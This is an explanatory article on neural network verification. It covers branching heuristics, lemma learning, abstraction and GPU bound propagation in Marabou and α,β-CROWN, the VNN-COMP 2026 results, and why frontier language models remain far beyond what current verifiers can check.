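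Davis and colleagues tested lookahead in Marabou with two ordinary rules, pseudo-impact and the older BaBSR, allowing 30 minutes per query. On 235 queries whose properties concern patterns of active and inactive neurons, lookahead raised the number solved from 30 to 47 with BaBSR and from 19 to 24 with pseudo-impact. On 120 queries about networks used in computer systems, it raised the number from 82 to 94 with pseudo-impact but left it at 80 with BaBSR. On the three larger digit networks, the number solved changed by at most six out of 500 with either rule, and sometimes fell.

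Moving the depth setting one step up or down reduced the largest gain from 17 queries to six, which makes it hard to predict how much lookahead would help on a new benchmark.

Lookahead slowed an easy query from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, of which lookahead itself took 2.17. On a hard query, it cut the total time from 538 to 66 seconds, including only seven seconds of lookahead. Lookahead takes limited time because it stops after the top levels of the search, but the time it saves can grow with the size of the search below.

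Davis and colleagues compared lookahead with filtered smart branching in α,β-CROWN, so they measured only the benefit of looking further ahead near the top of the search tree. They report average speed-ups of 15 to 24 per cent on UNSAT queries that needed branch and bound, although the average times they list fell by only 8 to 22 per cent. Lookahead solved only two more queries, 619 instead of 617 out of 1,072, so it mainly sped up proofs that α,β-CROWN could already complete.

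### Learning from the trial splits

A trial split can also establish facts that remain true after the verifier undoes it. Suppose that with ReLU A active, the input of ReLU B lies between 0.1 and 2, and with A inactive, it lies between 0.3 and 3. B is then active in both cases, so the verifier never has to split on it. Lookahead branching in Marabou already used such facts as a by-product, and Davis and Wu (2026) made learning them the main purpose in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*.

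Before the search begins, Davis and Wu's method tries both phases of every undecided ReLU, using a faster bound computation than lookahead branching does. Like iterative propagation, it fixes a ReLU in one phase if the other is impossible. It also records what each phase forces in other ReLUs, such as "if A is active, C is active". Davis and Wu call these facts lemmas and give them to a SAT solver, which can reject a case that contradicts them before the verifier computes any bounds for it. When the search fixes more phases for the whole query, the method can repeat the trials and find further lemmas.

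The lemmas also shorten conflicts. Suppose the verifier has found that A active, B active, C inactive and D active cannot occur together. If B must be active whenever A is, the conflict can omit B. If C must be active whenever A is, the pair "A active, C inactive" is already impossible and can replace the whole conflict.

Davis and Wu added the method to a version of Marabou that already used Picid's conflicts, and limited each query to 20 minutes. The table shows how many queries had each result before and after this change.

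| Benchmark | UNSAT | SAT | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 99 → 124 | 24 → 24 | 40 → 15 |
| Handwritten digits | 102 → 137 | 27 → 29 | 122 → 85 |
| Language processing (SafeNLP) | 242 → 266 | 596 → 575 | 238 → 235 |

The number of proofs rose on all three benchmarks, by 34 per cent on the digits. On SafeNLP, however, Marabou found 21 fewer counterexamples, which cancelled most of the gain. Davis and Wu attribute the drop to a change in search order, which can delay reaching the case that contains a counterexample.

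In Marabou, more than 90 per cent of attempts to shorten a conflict succeeded, while the SAT solver rejected only about 1 per cent of the cases it checked. Davis and Wu did not switch off the parts one at a time, so these rates do not establish which part produced the extra proofs. The trials took less than 3 per cent of the running time on ACAS Xu and SafeNLP, but 19 per cent on the digits.

The first lookahead paper did not use trial splits to fix phases in α,β-CROWN, on the grounds that this would be unsound with that verifier's bounds. Davis and Wu proved that any valid bounds are enough for soundness, and used the lemmas in α,β-CROWN too. The verifier gained one to four proofs on each of four image benchmarks. It lost no counterexamples, because an adversarial attack had found them all before branch and bound began.

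## How large a network can be verified, and how far that is from frontier models

The methods described so far search the original network more efficiently. Abstraction replaces the network with a simpler stand-in that allows everything the original can do, and possibly more. If the stand-in has no counterexample, the original has none either, and the answer is UNSAT. If the stand-in does have one, the verifier runs that input through the original network. If the original also produces a forbidden output, the answer is SAT. Otherwise the counterexample applies only to the stand-in, so the verifier makes the stand-in more exact and tries again.

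### Merging neurons

In 2020, Guy Katz's group used this idea to shrink networks by merging neurons. Suppose a network has two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(2x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + 2x2), y = h1 + h2.

The merged neuron takes the larger of the two weights on each input, and its outgoing weight is the sum of the two old ones:

h = ReLU(2x1 + 2x2), y′ = 2h.

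Because the inputs are never negative, h is at least as large as both h1 and h2, so y′ is never smaller than y. The largest possible value is 8 for y′ and 6 for y. The smaller network is therefore enough to answer UNSAT when the query is whether y can reach 9. For a query about 7, the smaller network has a counterexample at x1 = x2 = 1, but the original outputs only 6 there, so the verifier has to undo the merger.

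When merging neurons that lower the output, the method must use the smaller weights instead. It first has to copy any neuron that raises some later values and lowers others, which makes the network larger before merging can shrink it. The method helps only if the verifier can answer the query before undoing most of the mergers.

### Curved activation functions

Marabou 2.0 uses abstraction for a different purpose, to handle the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the closely related tanh function. Splitting can reduce a ReLU query to linear problems, but these functions are curved, and no finite number of splits makes them exactly linear. Wu and colleagues therefore gave Marabou a refinement mode that starts with a rough linear relaxation and adds detail only where needed to rule out a false counterexample.

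Suppose z lies between 0 and 4. On this range the sigmoid lies below each of its tangents and above the straight line joining its two ends. A first relaxation might allow an output of 0.98 at z = 2, where the true value is about 0.88. Adding the tangent at that point,

h ≤ 0.881 + 0.105(z − 2),

rules this out. If the false counterexample lies below the curve instead, for example at 0.75, a tangent does not help. The verifier can then split the range at z = 2 and use a separate straight line in each half, both closer to the curve than the original line.

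Each refinement removes the false counterexample that prompted it, but infinitely many others may remain, so the process may never end. The guarantee that verification of a ReLU network will eventually produce an answer therefore does not apply here.

Wu and colleagues developed this mode to study realistic changes to images. The Marabou team contributed a set of such queries to VNN-COMP, the annual competition of neural network verifiers. Each query joins a digit classifier to a second network that shears the image, and the verifier must determine whether the classifier still gives the right answer. By 2026, six verifiers could solve all 72 queries.

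### Bound propagation on GPUs

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that has won VNN-COMP every year since 2021, does most of its work without a linear-programming solver. It bounds each neuron by a linear function of the network's inputs.

The network y = h1 − h2 from the first section shows how this works. The upper edge of the triangle gives h1 ≤ 0.5x + 0.5. For the lower side of h2, the verifier can use any line h2 ≥ αx with a slope α between 0 and 1. Subtracting gives

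y ≤ (0.5 − α)x + 0.5.

With α = 0, the bound is 1, no better than the bound from simple intervals. With α = 0.5, x drops out and the bound is 0.5, the same as the linear-programming solver found. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes with the kind of gradient method used to train networks. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting at any time.

The β values incorporate the constraints from splits into the bound. For example, if x ranges from −1 to 1, then −x can be as large as 1. If a split restricts x to x ≥ 0, then βx is nonnegative for any β ≥ 0, so −x ≤ −x + βx. Setting β = 1 makes the right-hand side zero, which lowers the upper bound on −x from 1 to 0.

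These calculations are mainly matrix multiplications, which a GPU can do for many cases at once, so α,β-CROWN runs branch and bound on batches of cases.

To save time, the verifier used to compute the bounds on hidden neurons once at the start and keep them throughout the search. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) updates them quickly as the search proceeds. Suppose two inputs each lie between −1 and 1, and the bounds imply that any remaining counterexample must satisfy x1 + x2 ≥ 1. Neither input can then be negative, so the box of inputs shrinks to a quarter of its area, which tightens the bounds on every neuron. In one example with three hidden layers, this kind of update took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for a full recomputation. On some benchmarks the method reduced the number of cases by as much as 96 per cent.

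### The 2026 competition

Wu co-organised the 2026 competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Teams chose between cloud machines of equal cost, some with a GPU and some with more processor cores. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. The regular track had 3,373 queries. The table shows the four highest-ranked tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that the organisers could use for comparison.

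| Tool | Counterexamples found | Properties proved | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 1,161 | 1,947 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,093 | 1,586 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 998 | 1,639 | 2,637 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 | 1,551 |

SuperSimple runs an adversarial attack, then computes bounds for the whole query without ever splitting it, and stops if neither step gives an answer. It found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but proved only 27 per cent as many properties, so the more complex methods help mostly with proofs. Splitting does not account for the whole difference, because α,β-CROWN also used other techniques to tighten its bounds and ran on a GPU, while SuperSimple ran on CPUs.

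Vibecheck came second in its first year. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

Marabou was not among the 13 tools. It had come second in 2023, ahead of every other verifier that ran on ordinary processors, and third in 2024. In a test on 745 queries, version 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version of Marabou on 428 and at least ten times as fast on 263. But Wu and colleagues listed GPU support as future work in 2024, and by 2026 all the leading tools used GPUs. Some ideas tested in Marabou, such as lookahead, now also work in α,β-CROWN.

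Verifying the ACAS Xu queries has become much faster since Reluplex, which took more than four and a half days on a single property. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Both hardware and algorithms improved over those nine years, and the competition results do not separate their effects.

Larger image classifiers are still hard to verify, even when their developers train them to make it easier. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 were still undecided after 1,000 seconds.

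The number of timeouts varied widely between networks. One classifier of small colour photographs, trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range per pixel, had 658 timeouts, and a wider version had 1,433. Two networks with the same designs, trained and tested at 8/255, had only 134 and 132. Training for larger changes probably makes a network's behaviour easier to bound, but it also lowers accuracy. The narrower network classified 84 per cent of unaltered images correctly when trained for 2/255 and 57 per cent when trained for 8/255.

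### Why parameter counts mislead

The size of the largest verified network is a poor measure of what verifiers can do in general, and four of the 2026 benchmarks show why. The last column gives α,β-CROWN's results.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Question | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Can small changes to one or more pixels alter the label? | 18 of 18 |
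| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | Can the output pass a given number? | 32 of 32 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | Does every point in a box get the same label? | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Can changes of up to 1/255 per pixel alter the label? | 123 of 200 |

VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property in the VGG-16 benchmark. The 18 queries allowed changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. A change to one pixel leaves most of the input fixed, and if the change is small enough, few ReLUs can switch phase. The number of these undecided ReLUs then matters far more than the number of weights. The lattice networks have only two inputs, and most of their weights are zero.

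The transformer queries were harder partly because the team behind α,β-CROWN, which proposed them, had removed images that a simple bound computation could already verify and images for which an attack found a counterexample. The time limit was 100 seconds. The results therefore cannot show how much harder a transformer is to verify than a VGG network of the same size.

But transformers pose a problem that ReLU networks don't. Their attention mechanism multiplies together values that each depend on the input, then applies softmax, a function that turns scores into proportions. The verifier can't make either operation linear by fixing a few phases. The team had also simplified the networks, which had only two or three layers and classified about 60 per cent of images correctly. Even so, vision transformers accounted for 77 of the 209 queries that α,β-CROWN left unsolved in the regular track,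 though only 200 of the track's 3,373 queries involved them.

Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. These results need caution because the benchmark contains almost no known counterexamples that would expose a false proof. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, note that two years earlier the α,β-CROWN team found an error that could lead Marabou to report false proofs on the transformer benchmark. Marabou passed these queries to the optimiser Gurobi, which could report that no solution existed even where counterexamples were expected.

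A verifier can guard against such errors by producing a proof for a separate, simpler program to check. Marabou has done this for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries. The competition does not yet require proofs of UNSAT answers, but Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal.

### Three gaps between these networks and frontier models

Ladner and colleagues, including Wu, still describe neural network verification as an open problem. For frontier language models, the problem has at least three parts.

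The most obvious gap is size. Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. At four bytes each, its weights would take up four terabytes. The GPU that most teams used in the 2026 competition has 24 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill about 170 of these GPUs.

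Verification needs memory for both the network's weights and the linear functions that bound each neuron. In α,β-CROWN, these normally have to fit on one GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explores how to divide them among several GPUs, using methods developed for training large models. This could remove the memory limit, but it would not by itself tighten the bounds or reduce the number of cases to split.

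The second gap is architecture. Language models are transformers far deeper than the simplified ones in the competition. They also generate text one piece at a time and feed each piece back in as input. Marabou has handled a small version of this problem. Researchers used it to find out whether a robot could get stuck in a loop. They joined several copies of the robot's control network, one for each time step, and checked whether the robot could return to its starting state. Marabou found such loops, including some where other search methods found none, and researchers later observed similar loops in a real robot. A language model's answer can run to thousands of steps, and each step would add another copy of a much larger network.

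The third gap is that a verifier needs a mathematical description of the forbidden outputs, and nobody has one for most of what a language model should not do. Unlimited computing power would not close this gap. Such a description can be short for a narrow system. Marabou has checked Decima, a neural network that schedules computing jobs, for the property that users cannot get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. The property held for the vast majority of the job profiles examined and failed for some. There is no comparable way to write "Do not help anyone build a weapon" as inequalities, because whether an answer helps depends on its meaning, who reads it and what they already know.

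The sentence classifiers in the table show how much a formal property can leave out. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can disclose that it is one. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers generated variations of a sentence, drew the smallest box containing all the resulting lists, and asked whether a small network with 128 ReLUs gives every point in the box the right label. α,β-CROWN solved every query. But a proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers. A new paraphrase may also fall outside the box, and many points inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

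### Guarantees for whole AI systems

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Barrett and colleagues, addresses the missing specification directly. It argues that high-stakes AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees, and proposes an approach with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which provides a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a proof that harm is impossible.

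This moves the specification from the system's outputs to their consequences. A rule against causing an explosion may be easier to state than a list of every sentence that could contribute to one. But the proof is only as good as the world model, and nobody has a reliable mathematical model of human behaviour, biology or a whole economy. A system could meet its specification in the model and still cause harm in reality.

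The same difficulty arises on a much smaller scale in one of the 2026 benchmarks, on the stability of a simulated drone and its neural controller. α,β-CROWN solved all 80 queries, proving 68 properties and finding 12 counterexamples. But to keep the problem simple, the benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them, and the proofs apply to that approximation. Extending them to a real drone would require limits on the approximation error and on effects such as wind and faulty sensors.

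One reply to the objection is that the large model itself may not need verification. If it writes a program or designs a controller, engineers can verify that program or controller instead. They could also let the large model propose actions and have a small, verified controller block the unsafe ones. Current verifiers can handle some components of this size. In another 2026 benchmark, verifiers had to determine whether neural safety certificates for simple control tasks hold at every state within set limits, rather than only near a few test points. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 queries and found counterexamples for six of them.

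This approach works best when the output has a precise purpose, as a flight controller's does. It helps much less with advice, persuasion or open-ended research, where the effects of the text depend on what people do with it. A small controller also needs its own definition of an unsafe action, and it can block only the actions that pass through it.
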